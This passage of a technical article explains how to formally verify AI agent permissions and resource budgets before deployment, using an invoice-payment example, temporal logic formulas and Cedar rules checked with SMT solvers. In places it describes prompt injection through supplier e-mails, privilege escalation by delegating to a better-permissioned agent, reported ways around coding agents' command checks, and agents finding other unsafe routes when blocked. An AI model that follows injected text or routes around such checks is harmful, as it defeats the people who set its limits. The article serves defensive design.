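# Design-time verification of AI agent permissions and resource budgets

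## Agent permissions and budgets, and what it means to verify them

Design-time verification of AI agent permissions and resource budgets means proving, before a system of AI agents goes into service, limits on what the agents can do and how much of each resource they can use. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, usually a call to a tool. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a database or a bank account. The proofs use formal methods, which are techniques for describing a program or design mathematically and deriving facts about all of its possible runs.

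Most of the techniques are decades old, but their use on agents is new and the evidence for it is limited. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) searched six databases, found 38 relevant studies from 2022 to 2026, and gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest available rating for certainty.

Such proofs are in demand partly because agents read text written by strangers, and an instruction hidden in that text can redirect them, an attack called prompt injection. Every step an agent takes also costs money, and *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cost overruns. Many faults lie in the design of the whole system and have little to do with the model. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (2026) cites a breakdown that attributes 44.2% of issues to poor system design, such as ambiguous roles or workflows, and notes that developers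 can assemble unsafe chains of agents without being warned at design time.

### The parts of an agent system

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and run external tools. The non-AI components are ordinary software, and the tools are ordinary functions. Coordination code, which many papers call scaffolding, starts the agents, passes messages between them and runs the tool calls that the model proposes. An agent may also start child agents, each with its own prompt and tools.

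A conventional controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote and could inspect beforehand, whereas an agent plans while it is running. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent by a goal, a memory, an interface of available actions and observations, and a "policy generator", which works out the course of action. Nobody can check an agent's plan for Tuesday's invoices on Monday, because the plan does not exist yet, but one can examine the set of plans the system could produce.

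*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) examines "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads. Program analysis can determine from a script's source code every effect the script could have. No comparable analysis exists for the model, whose output depends on its weights, the prompt and random sampling. Metere therefore analyses the scripts but describes only the tool calls through which the model can affect anything. The preprint promotes Metere's own software, but other groups also divide the system at the tool calls.

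Suppose a company uses agents to pay its suppliers. One coordinator receives a batch of invoices. Three readers open supplier e-mail and extract amounts, due dates and bank details. One payment agent can submit payments to the bank, and a human approves the payments. The company requires that only the payment agent submit payments, and only after approval. It also requires that a batch cost at most 5 dollars in model usage. Each of the five agents makes at most 10 model calls per batch, and each call costs at most 4 cents.

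### Permission, authority and budget

A permission is a rule that allows a named agent to perform a named action on a named resource. For example, the payment agent may submit payments from the company's account. Authority is broader and covers everything an agent can cause, directly or through other agents and tools. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of a system file that Alice has permission to read and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, though he still lacks permission. His authority depends both on how the permissions are arranged (Alice can read the file and can talk to Bob) and on how Alice behaves. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both ideas.

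The readers in the invoice system are in Bob's position. None of them may submit a payment, but a reader reports bank details to the coordinator, which passes them to the payment agent, which sends money to that account. So the readers have some authority over payments, and so does anyone who can send them an e-mail. A review of the permission list would miss this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point by replacing the question "which credential is used?" with the question of whose authority a call exercises, for what task, and through which chain of delegation.

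*AuthorityLens* (2026) measures authority by listing the groups of participants that can jointly bring about a given outcome, such as a payment leaving the account. A control changes authority only if it removes a route to the outcome or requires more participants on the routes that remain. The approval rule adds a participant, because the payment agent can pay only together with the approver. The analysis covered 599 outcomes and 13 configurations of three coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI), and found ways around the command checks in Codex and OpenCode.

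Capabilities are one way to keep authority close to permission. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and allows its use. Miller and Shapiro explain the idea with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` receives two names as plain text, so it needs access to every file the user might have named. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` receives two files that the shell has already opened, and could do its job with access to nothing else. An agent with the bank password is like `cp`, while one with a token for one payment of one amount to one payee is like `cat`. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent's capability name the resource, the operation, bounds on values, an expiry date, any required approval, and whether the holder may pass it on. If the holder passes it on, the receiver should get no more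 permission than the holder has, a rule called attenuation.

A budget is an upper limit on the tokens (the units of text by which providers bill), calls, money or time for a task. Foster uses the word for a constraint that the agent itself reasons about, spending more on a valuable goal and less on a trivial one, but a proof needs only the upper limit. Budgets differ from permissions because a budget applies to a running total. Without the limit of 10 calls per agent, every model call in the invoice system could cost less than 4 cents and the batch could still cost 50 dollars. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns more generally that a plan can break the policy even when each step is safe on its own.

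### Proof, testing and checks at run time

A test runs the system on chosen cases. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes an elaborate form in which a gateway between the agent and its tools can return falsified results, an automated tester adapts its messages to the agent's behaviour, and a separate verifier for each case judges the outcome from the state of the environment, the tool calls and the agent's responses. Such tests exercise the real model and can catch bad judgement that a proof about permissions would miss. But passing them shows only that the agent behaved acceptably in those runs. Since the model samples its output, it may fail the same case the next time.

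A run-time check inspects each action just before it happens. *LEANGUARD* (2026) places a verifier between the model and its tools, and a call runs only if it meets a policy written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. This works even for plans nobody foresaw, but the check reacts only to what comes up during a run. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an e-mail workflow in which a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority messages and forgets to connect it to the sending step. A search of the workflow graph finds this fault before deployment, while a run-time check can't report it until a normal-priority message arrives and gets stuck.

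A budget meter can halt a batch when its spending reaches 5 dollars, but by then the money is spent and half the invoices may still be unprocessed. If a proof shows before the run that no batch can reach 5 dollars, the meter will never have to halt one.

Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues classified, 15 check before execution, 8 at run time and 6 afterwards (the other 9 have no defined moment). The boundary between the first two groups is not firm, because it is possible to prove properties of a run-time check in advance. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) does so by induction. The starting state satisfies the safety condition, and the monitor allows only actions that preserve it, so every state the system can reach satisfies it, whatever the model proposes. A condition that is true at the start and preserved by every step is called an invariant, and much of design-time verification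 consists of finding one. The proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the system translates the model's intentions faithfully into formal terms. The second assumption seems weaker, and the paper describes such translation as an open research problem.

Proofs of this kind remain rare in permission systems for agents. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals as of early summer 2026. Eleven used a formal notation for their policies, and none included a proof that its enforcement code was correct. *LEANGUARD* goes further by including a proof that its decision procedure is correct.

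### Soundness, false alarms and counterexamples

A check is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it never approves a system that violates the property. A check can be sound without perfect knowledge of the system. Miller and Shapiro point out that nobody can predict in general whether a given party will ever gain a permission, because that depends on every program that might pass it on. They add that a conservative estimate can still give "a reliable 'no' or 'maybe'".

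Metere's analysis of scripts shows how the trick works. Let E(p) be the set of effects that script p can really have, and let D be the set of effects that its declaration allows. Calculating E(p) exactly may be impossible, so the analyser calculates a larger set Ê(p) that is certain to contain it. If Ê(p) ⊆ D, then

E(p) ⊆ Ê(p) ⊆ D,

and the script is safe. If Ê(p) contains something outside D, the result is a "maybe". Either the script really can misbehave, or the offending effect exists only in the estimate, and then the warning is a false alarm. Suppose a reader's script saves each invoice in a folder named after the supplier. An analyser that cannot work out the folder name has to record "may write to any file", and it will reject a script that in fact writes only where it should.

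False alarms matter because developers stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. In *$\lambda_A$*, Liu (2026) measured them for a tool that looks for structural errors in agent configurations collected from GitHub. When the tool read only the configuration files, 54% of its warnings were correct. On a sample of 175, where it also read the accompanying Python code, 96% to 100% were correct. Much of what defines an agent is evidently in code outside its configuration file, so a checker that doesn't read that code cannot reliably identify errors.

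When a good checker rejects a design, it gives a counterexample, a concrete request or run that breaks the property. Metere defines the verification problem as producing either a certificate that a machine can check or a session that violates the rule. In the e-mail workflow, Agentproof prints the path from the start through classification and routing to the drafting step that leads nowhere. For an approval rule, the tool deletes every human-approval step from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the sensitive tool, the path it took bypasses human approval. The developer should then read the path carefully, because the graph records which step may follow which, and a condition in the real program might rule that path out.

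Every proof is about a simplified mathematical description of the system, and Xavier and colleagues state that theirs depends on extracting the graph correctly from the framework's code. If the bank also accepts payments through an old interface that the description omits, money can leave without approval even though the proof that payments need approval is mathematically valid.

### Free choice

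Nobody can predict a language model's next output, so verification usually assumes free choice, meaning that the model can pick any available action, with any arguments, at every step.

Foster's definition of a safe agent helps show why this works. Let h be the history of a run so far, and let A(h) be the set of actions the system offers the model at that point. A policy π picks an action π(h) from A(h). Foster calls the agent safe if every state it can reach, under any policy the generator may produce, lies in a set of acceptable states. Nobody can list the policies a given language model may produce, but they all pick from A(h), so a proof of safety for every policy that picks from A(h) covers the model. The proof needs no facts about the model's weights or training, so it still holds if the model is replaced.

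Several lines of work make this assumption under different names. Metere describes an adversarial oracle that only the tool interface constrains. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes model checking with the model's outputs as "nondeterministic choices", and identifies the number of states that long tasks generate as a likely problem. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) give the example of a calculator agent that answers by writing a program. The surrounding code declares that the program must produce an integer and do nothing else. If a user asks the agent to delete all files on the server and then compute a factorial, the model may well write a program that does both. A type checker rejects that program before it runs, because the declared type does not allow deleting files. The guarantee holds for any program that passes the check, however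 the model came to write it.

Modelling the agent's choice as free therefore also covers malicious text. An e-mail that reads "our bank account has changed, please pay here at once" can change which action the payment agent picks but not which actions are available, and the proof already allows for the worst pick. There is also an argument that no weaker assumption would be safe. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) considers two situations that look identical to an agent. In one, a real supplier has changed banks. In the other, an impostor has written the same message and contradicted nothing the agent could verify. Since the agent has the same information in both situations, it must pay with the same probability. Raising that probability helps the impostor, and lowering it blocks the real supplier. Better verification, such as a telephone call to the supplier, can separate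 the two situations, but better training of the model cannot do so while the information stays the same.

Free choice causes false alarms, because a proof may not assume that a sensible model would avoid an action. If the payment agent held the bank password, A(h) would include every possible payment at every moment, and the approval rule would be false. Foster expects direct proofs over every possible policy to be intractable or empty for this sort of reason, and recommends enforcing the important limits in a small trusted mechanism outside the model. In 2003, Miller and Shapiro raised a related objection to analyses that treated every program as hostile. Those analyses had "proved" that certain policies were impossible to enforce, because they ignored programs written to enforce them. For agents, this means granting free choice to the models but describing the coordination code as written.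 If that code refuses to forward a payment without a matching approval, the proof may rely on the refusal.

A proof under free choice does not show whether the chosen actions are useful. An invoice system that never pays anybody meets both of the company's requirements. The proof also does not help if the approver signs a fraudulent payment, because the rule requires only an approval. Dantas and colleagues report one study of tool-using agents in which, even with 94% of unsafe actions blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. The researchers stress that nobody has replicated this result, but it is still a good reason to test usefulness separately.

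### The order of work

Dantas and colleagues divide the field into specification, verification and enforcement. In practice, verification divides further, and the steps for the invoice system are as follows.

1. State the requirements precisely. "Only after approval" leaves open whether one approval covers a whole batch, and whether it lapses if the amount changes afterwards. Someone also has to decide whether failed model calls count towards the 5 dollars.
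2. Check the permission rules by themselves. Do they allow any request that the requirements forbid, such as a payment submitted by a reader?
3. Model the system. This means writing down the agents, the tools, the approver and the messages between them in a notation exact enough to calculate with.
4. Check the behaviour of that model. Permission rules look at one request at a time, while "after" concerns the order of events, so a checker has to search the possible orders for a payment that comes before its approval. The same search can reveal a batch in which the coordinator waits for ever.
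5. Bound the cost, by deriving from the call limits and the prices the most that any run can spend.
6. Enforce the assumptions. The earlier steps took for granted that the bank accepts payments only from the payment agent and that no call costs more than 4 cents. The running system has to keep both true.

One pass through the steps is rarely enough, because a counterexample found in the fourth often comes from a gap in the first.

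### The fixed-structure assumption

Most of these methods also assume a fixed structure, with a known, finite list of components and the connections between them. Agentproof defines a workflow in terms of a finite set of steps, and Dantas and colleagues found that most of the approaches that check before execution need a finite workflow graph specified in advance.

Agents can break the assumption because a model can choose to start other agents and find new tools. Foster notes that a child agent may outlive its parent. In the invoice budget, five agents with 10 calls each at 4 cents can spend at most 2 dollars, well under the limit of 5. If the coordinator starts extra readers on a busy day, each can spend another 40 cents. Twelve agents can spend at most 4.80 dollars, but a thirteenth raises the possible total to 5.20. A newly found tool may also open a route to the bank that was not in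 the graph. Xavier and colleagues list such changes among the threats to their method, and warn that its guarantees may no longer hold unless someone verifies the altered graph again.

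## Writing permission and budget requirements that can be checked

A checker needs each requirement written as a formula. Formulas are built from propositions, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "a reader is submitting a payment". A run of the system is a sequence of moments, and a formula specifies which runs are acceptable.

The invoice system needs four kinds of requirement. An invariant must hold at every moment (only the payment agent can pay). An ordering rule requires one event to happen before another (no payment without earlier approval). A quantitative limit caps a running total (spending cannot exceed 5 dollars). An information-flow rule stops one thing from influencing another (the text of an e-mail cannot change the payee). The company did not ask for an information-flow rule, which would limit the authority that e-mail senders have over payments.

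### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds time to the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, define two basic operators, X and U, and derive F and G from them:

- X p ("next") means that p is true at the next moment.
- p U q ("until") means that q is true now or later, and p is true at every moment before that.
- F p ("finally") means that p is true now or at some later moment.
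- G p ("globally") means that p is true now and at every later moment.

A system satisfies an LTL formula if all of its runs satisfy it. A related logic, CTL, can also express that something is possible. In CTL, AG p means that p is true in every state the system can reach, AF p means that every continuation eventually reaches a state where p is true, and EF p means that at least one continuation does.

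### The four requirements as formulas

The invariant is the easiest. Let pay(a) be true at the moment when agent a submits a payment. For the coordinator and each of the three readers, the company requires

G ¬pay(a).

The ordering is harder than it looks. For one particular invoice, let pay and approve mark the moments of payment and approval. The obvious formula is ¬pay U approve, and an expert in the study by Cosler and colleagues translated "a can only happen if b happened before" in just this way. But "until" requires the approval to come eventually. If the approver rejects an invoice and nobody pays it, the formula is false although nothing went wrong. Another example from the same study has a formula that avoids the problem:

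(F pay) → (¬pay U (approve ∧ ¬pay)).

Trying both formulas on a few short runs shows where they differ.

| Run | ¬pay U approve | (F pay) → (¬pay U (approve ∧ ¬pay)) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, then payment | true | true |
| Payment, then approval | false | false |
| No approval, no payment | false | true |
| Approval and payment at the same moment | true | false |
| Approval, then two payments | true | true |

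As the last row shows, neither formula stops the company from paying the same invoice twice. Preventing that takes a separate requirement, G(pay → X G ¬pay). If an approval should lapse when the amount changes, the propositions have to include the amount, so that approval of $900 doesn't count as approval of $9,000.

The budget, in cents, is

G (spent ≤ 500).

Here the model of the system needs a variable, spent, that starts at 0 and grows by the full 4 cents at the start of every model call, including calls that later fail. If spent grew only when a call finished, and the coordination code allowed a call whenever spent + 4 ≤ 500, all three readers could start a call at once at 496 cents, and the total would reach 508.

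### Why information flow needs two runs

Suppose an e-mail contains an account number and the company pays into that account. This could be theft, or the supplier register (the company's own list of accounts) may have already contained the number. To find out whether the e-mail affected the payment, one has to compare this run with another in which the e-mail is different.

No single run can show that a system breaks the rule. For any run, we can describe a system that ignores its e-mail and always makes exactly the payments in that run. This system satisfies the rule and can produce the run. A counterexample is therefore always a pair of runs. LTL formulas are evaluated on one run at a time, so LTL cannot express the rule exactly.

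Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind noninterference. Let account(r, s) be the account into which the company pays supplier s in run r. For every two runs r and r′ with the same register contents throughout, and every supplier s paid in both, the company requires

account(r, s) = account(r′, s),

whatever the e-mails contain. An e-mail may still affect whether a supplier gets money, and how much.

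The definition above compares all pairs of runs, including pairs in which the language models choose differently. Requiring only that the e-mail leave the set of possible accounts unchanged would be too weak. If the payment agent can type in any account number, that set contains every account regardless of the e-mail, so a system that any fraudster can steer would pass.

There are two practical ways to check noninterference. A checker can compare two copies of the modelled system that have the same register but different e-mails, and look for a point where they pay different accounts. (Process calculi express a similar comparison as an equivalence between processes.) Or the company can adopt the stricter rule that, in every single run, each payment to a supplier goes to the account in the register. This rule implies noninterference and can be stated as an ordinary invariant.

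Both depend on the condition "the same register contents throughout". If a clerk updates the register because an email asked for it, the email has changed the payee in a way the definition doesn't cover. Protection then depends on how well the clerk checks the change when phoning the supplier.

### A checklist of thirty properties

A published list of properties makes it easier to avoid forgetting a requirement. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists 16 properties for a host agent and 14 for the life cycle of a subtask. A host agent splits a user's request into subtasks and hands these to other agents and tools, much as the coordinator does with a batch of invoices. A subtask moves through states such as "ready", "in progress" and "completed".

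| Group | Host agent | Subtask | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness (progress) | 6 | 6 | Every request eventually gets a response |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | A cancelled subtask stays cancelled |
| Completeness | 1 | – | Every request leads to a plan or a clarification |
| Fairness | 2 | – | Every call to another agent eventually gets a response |
| Reachability | 2 | – | The host agent can reach a state in which it replies |
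| Transition constraints | – | 3 | A scheduled retry goes ahead if the retry policy permits |

One safety property concerns dependencies. The subtasks form a graph whose arrows show which subtask needs the result of which, and the arrows into a subtask come from its "parents". The property is

AG (invoke(i) → every parent of i is completed).

If approval is a parent of payment in the graph, this property ensures that approval comes before payment. But in this framework a language model creates the graph. If it leaves approval out, payment has no unfinished parent, and the property holds even when the company pays without approval. The company would still need its own formula requiring approval before payment.

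Another property, AG (invoke(e) → validated(e)), allows the host agent to call only agents and tools that have passed validation. Allegrini and colleagues assume that validation works correctly. Even then, the property does not restrict which agents may make which requests. In their example of privilege escalation, an agent without access to a sensitive tool delegates an innocent-sounding task to an agent that has access. If the second agent passed validation, the property holds throughout the attack.

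The properties also need checking against each other. One requires every subtask in the "dispatching" state (on its way to another agent) to reach "in progress" eventually, written as AG (dispatching → AF in progress). Another requires cancellation to be permanent. The two conflict if a user can cancel a subtask while it is dispatching, so anyone who adopts the list must either forbid cancellation in that state or allow "cancelled" as an outcome in the first property.

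The thirty properties are a good source of requirements about order and progress but a poor source of requirements about permissions and budgets, because none of them limits resource use, compares two runs or reserves an action for a particular agent.

### How well language models translate requirements

Few people can write temporal logic, so a language model might be used to translate requirements into it. Dantas and colleagues consider this kind of translation the bottleneck of the whole field. They report that 96.1% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, were well formed, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. For temporal logic, they report that 44.4% to 86.11% were correct. Each range comes from a single study, and neither is the accuracy of a single model.

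The PDDL figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well models translate text descriptions of stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles into PDDL. *Planetarium* turned each translation into a graph of objects and facts, added the facts that the goal implied, and checked whether the result matched the graph of the correct answer. GPT-4o, given no examples, produced PDDL that was 96.1% well formed, 94.4% solvable and 24.8% correct. A planner could therefore have solved nearly all of GPT-4o's problems, but most were not the problems described in the text. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, after training on the task. Many errors came from models adding object types that the supplied description did not have. Toy puzzles are weak evidence about permission rules, and Dantas and colleagues give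 this claim their lowest rating for certainty.

Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that a model would find hard to translate into temporal logic, and collected 36. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, translated 16 correctly (44.4%). The total rose to 31 (86.11%) only after people corrected parts of the translations by hand, in up to three rounds, so the higher figure measures a model working with a person who can read LTL. The test was also strict, because at least nine of the sentences were ambiguous and, as *LTLGuard* (2026) points out, only the expert's intended reading counted as correct. Two engineers could easily disagree, for example, about "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps". The expert meant that b holds now or at the next moment, but the tool produced a formula in which b holds exactly two moments later.

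Newer models do better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, and four of the six models produced at least one correct formula within five attempts 93% of the time, though someone still has to pick the correct one. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, with English descriptions of 897 distinct, randomly generated formulas. Given a few examples, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69.0% right and GPT-5.5 got 66.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, which is mildly encouraging for permission rules, most of which are short.

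A bigger worry is that models score lower when they have to use specific names. The random formulas used placeholders such as "prop_1". When Bayat and colleagues replaced these with the coloured regions of a robot's map, Opus 4.7's score dropped to 48.4%. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found even lower scores for older models that had to use the propositions of a given context: 14.7% for GPT-4o and 15.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both with five examples. The main error was using names that did not match the context or did not exist in it. A requirement about payments has to use the real names of agents and tools, so it resembles these tests more than the ones with placeholders.

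Automatic syntax checks do not ensure that a formula has the right meaning. With the full LTLGuard tool, the small model Mistral-7B wrote valid formulas 92.8% of the time, up from 10.0%, but only 38.5% had the right meaning. A better safeguard is to translate the formula back into English. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed grammatical rules, so that the language model cannot repeat its mistake in the translation, and ask the user to confirm the result before continuing. For ¬pay U approve, the user would read the clumsy sentence "no payment holds until approval holds" and would still have to notice that it does not allow for an invoice being rejected.

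### Requirements that hold for the wrong reason

A formula that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because the design passes the check and nothing reveals the mistake. A formula that is too strict usually gets noticed, because the checker returns a counterexample and the developer sees that it is harmless. For example, Codex once translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), which requires both to hold at all times. If a is a payment and b is its approval, the formula requires a payment at every moment, so any sensible design fails the check.

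The formula G(pay → approved) is vacuously true of a system that never pays, because its condition never occurs. A wrong name can cause the same problem. If the formula mentions submit_payment but the real tool is create_payment, the condition never occurs and the requirement holds however the system behaves. The invented names in *NeuroNL2LTL* could make requirements vacuously true in this way.

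The remedy is to also check EF p for every requirement of the form G(p → q), which means checking that the system can reach a state in which p is true. The list by Allegrini and colleagues includes such a check. Two of its properties apply only once the language model has built a graph of subtasks, and a third requires that the system can reach a state in which the model builds one. For the invoice system, EF pay also fails for the useless design that never pays anybody.

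This doesn't help if the second half of the formula is always true, for instance because a programming error marks every invoice as approved from the start. To find such faults, the developer can break the design on purpose and confirm that the check fails:

- Allow a reader to submit payments. The invariant should fail.
- Remove the approval step. The ordering should fail.
- Raise the limit from 10 calls per agent to 26. Five agents at 4 cents a call can then spend 5.20 dollars, so the budget should fail. At 25 calls they can spend exactly 5 dollars, and it should still pass.
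- Let the coordinator take account numbers from e-mails. The comparison of two runs should fail.

If a check passes on a design with a deliberate fault, the formula or the model of the system is wrong. If the check fails, the counterexample is still worth reading, because it may be unrelated to that fault.

Breaking the design does not reveal a route to the bank that the model of the system leaves out. If a reader can also pay through a web browser, a formula that forbids readers to call the payment tool stays true even when a reader pays that way. It is safer to write the requirement about the effect, money leaving the account, and to record whether each tool can cause it. A browser or a command line can, unless something restricts it. A developer can test the wording by giving a reader a dummy tool that moves money. The formula will fail if it is about the effect, but pass if it is only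 about the payment tool. Asking the bank for every way money can leave the account may also reveal routes the agent team did not know about, such as a direct debit.

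## Checking the permission rules with a solver

Once the requirements are precise, a developer can check the permission rules against them. A payment request contains an amount and an account number, and there are too many combinations to test each one. A solver can check them all at once using a formula that describes the requests.

A satisfiability solver takes a formula with unknowns and looks for values that make it true. If such values exist, the solver prints them and the formula is called satisfiable; otherwise it is called unsatisfiable. The simplest solvers handle only unknowns that are true or false. They guess a value for one unknown, work out what follows, and go back when they reach a contradiction. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) can also reason about numbers, strings and sets, which permission rules need.

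### From rules to a formula

A request names a principal (whoever is asking), an action and a resource, and may carry other data. Each rule is a condition on requests. Let P₁ … Pₙ be the conditions of the allow rules and F₁ … Fₘ those of the deny rules. If deny rules always win, the rules as a whole allow exactly the requests that satisfy

allow = (P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ).

Let bad describe the requests that the requirements forbid. The developer gives the solver the formula allow ∧ bad. Any solution it finds is a forbidden request that the rules let through.

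Suppose the invoice company has two rules, written here in Cedar, an open-source rule language from Amazon Web Services (AWS):

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payment_agent",
  action == Action::"submit_payment",
  resource == Account::"company"
) when { context.approved };

permit (
  principal in Group::"invoice_team",
  action,
  resource in Folder::"finance"
);
```

The second rule exists so that the coordinator can look up suppliers in the register. It names no particular action, so it covers all of them. The team consists of the coordinator and the payment agent, and the finance folder contains both the register and the company's bank account. Writing p, a and r for the principal, action and resource, we get

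allow = (p = payment agent ∧ a = pay ∧ r = account ∧ approved) ∨ (p ∈ team ∧ r ∈ finance)

bad = (a = pay ∧ p ≠ payment agent).

The first half of "allow" contradicts "bad", because p cannot both be and not be the payment agent. The second half does not, and the solver returns a counterexample:

| Part of the request | Value |
|---|---|
| Principal | coordinator |
| Action | submit_payment |
| Resource | company account |
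| Approved | false |

The developer could take the coordinator out of the team, but this makes the formula unsatisfiable only for the current membership list. If the developer leaves membership open, so that the solver may put any agent in the team, the counterexample returns. A better repair is to restrict the second rule to `action == Action::"read"`. The first half of "allow" still contradicts "bad", and the second half now does too, because an action cannot be both reading and paying. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable whoever joins the team.

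The same repair fixes a second fault, which the first query does not cover. The payment agent is also in the team, so the old rules let it pay without approval. The query allow ∧ a = pay ∧ ¬approved detects this fault. A third query should confirm that allow ∧ a = pay is satisfiable, which means the rules still allow some payments.

### What Cedar leaves out

For some kinds of formula, no procedure can always decide whether a solution exists, and a solver may run out of time or stop without an answer. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language designed to avoid this. Cedar has no general loops, and its rules cannot change data. Rules can match strings only against simple wildcard patterns and can multiply whole numbers only by constants. They can search only by testing membership in a set or a group.

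Groups can still cause false alarms. Suppose a rule applies only if team A is inside team B and team B is inside team A. Real groups never form such a circle, but a solver will report a request that satisfies the rule unless it is given the constraint that no team is inside itself. Imposing this constraint on every possible team makes the problem undecidable, so Cedar's translator imposes it only on the teams and other items that the rules being checked refer to. There are finitely many of these, and Cutler and colleagues show that constraining them is enough.

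As a result, Cedar's analysis gives definite answers. If it reports that a property holds, the property holds for every request and every group membership that fits the declared types, and any violation it reports is real. In 2024 the proof of this guarantee existed only on paper. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, published in June 2025, reports that AWS has since completed it in Lean, the proof language that *LEANGUARD* also uses. On three small sample applications, translating and solving took about 75 milliseconds on average.

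Cutler and colleagues also used Lean to prove properties of the way Cedar makes decisions:

- A matching deny rule always blocks the request.
- Cedar refuses a request that no allow rule matches.
- When Cedar skips rules to save time, it skips only rules that could not have matched.
- Rules that pass Cedar's validator do not fail because of a wrong type or a missing attribute, provided that the items they mention exist.

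The last property matters because, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error. Suppose a deny rule blocks payments to suppliers whose risk score is above 7, and a new supplier has no score. Evaluating the deny rule causes an error, so Cedar ignores it, and the payment goes through if an allow rule matches. The validator rejects such a rule unless it first checks that the score exists.

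These proofs apply to a version of Cedar written in Lean, but the version in use is written in Rust. The developers run both on random inputs and compare the results, which has exposed nearly two dozen bugs. Even if the code enforces the rules correctly, the rules themselves may be wrong.

### Comparing two versions of the rules

Rules change often, and a solver can compare the old version with the new one using just two queries. One looks for a request that only the new rules allow, and the other for a request that only the old rules allow. Cedar's analyser combines the two answers into one of four verdicts.

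| Allowed only by the new rules | Allowed only by the old rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | equivalent |
| some | none | more permissive |
| none | some | less permissive |
| some | some | incomparable |

The verdict for the repaired invoice rules is "less permissive", as intended, but the repair may have blocked more than payments. If the developer adds the condition a ≠ pay to the query for lost requests, the solver might return a request by the coordinator to correct a supplier's telephone number, which the old rule allowed and the new one doesn't.

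AWS gives an example of a mistake that is easy to overlook. A photo-sharing application has one rule that lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into three simpler rules, one of which denies access to private files. Owners can then no longer see their own private photos, and the analyser reports that the new version is less permissive.

The analyser's result holds only for the declared list of actions. Cutler and colleagues merged two rules, one for writing to a code repository and one for triage, into a single rule that covered both, and the analyser confirmed that it was equivalent to the originals. They then declared a new action in the "write" group. The merged rule covered this action but the original rules did not, so the two versions were no longer equivalent. For agents, this means repeating the analysis whenever someone adds a tool.

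### Cedar in front of an agent's tools

Amazon now uses Cedar to control what agents do through Policy, a feature of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Policy became generally available on 3 March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts the traffic between agents and tools and checks each request against Cedar rules kept outside the agent's code. The gateway blocks any request that no rule allows, but it controls only the calls that pass through it.

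AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a process in which an administrator can write rules in English and a language model translates them into Cedar. A validator then checks that the rules refer to real tools and parameters, which should catch invented names like those in the translations into temporal logic. Next, a solver-based analyser looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. One of AWS's examples requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". When the administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, the analyser checks them together, and the operation fails if, for instance, a deny rule completely cancels an allow rule.

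AgentCore also omits tools that the rules would always deny from the list it gives the agent. AWS argues that this prevents the model from trying to use them. A model could still guess a tool's name, so a proof under free choice should not rely on the omission. It doesn't need to, because the gateway would refuse the call anyway.

General checks for suspicious rules cannot show whether a rule does what its author intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* accidentally gives an example. The stated requirement is that refunds be "$500 or less", but the rule's condition is `context.input.amount < 500`, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The rule is neither impossible nor always true, so none of the checks above would flag it. If someone wrote the requirement as a formula and asked the solver for a case where the rule and the formula disagree, it would return the amount 500.

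A solver's proof also assumes that the data in a request is accurate. AWS distinguishes between data in the user's signed login token, which the model cannot alter, and the arguments of the tool call, which the model writes. A limit on the refund amount works even though the model writes the amount, because the tool will refund that same amount. But if the payment agent fills in "approved" in the invoice rules as an argument, a malicious e-mail may cause it to write "true", and the gateway will let the payment through. The proof that no payment goes through without approved = true is still correct, but it doesn't show that the payment was really approved, so the value has to come from the approval system.

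### Google's verifier for CEL

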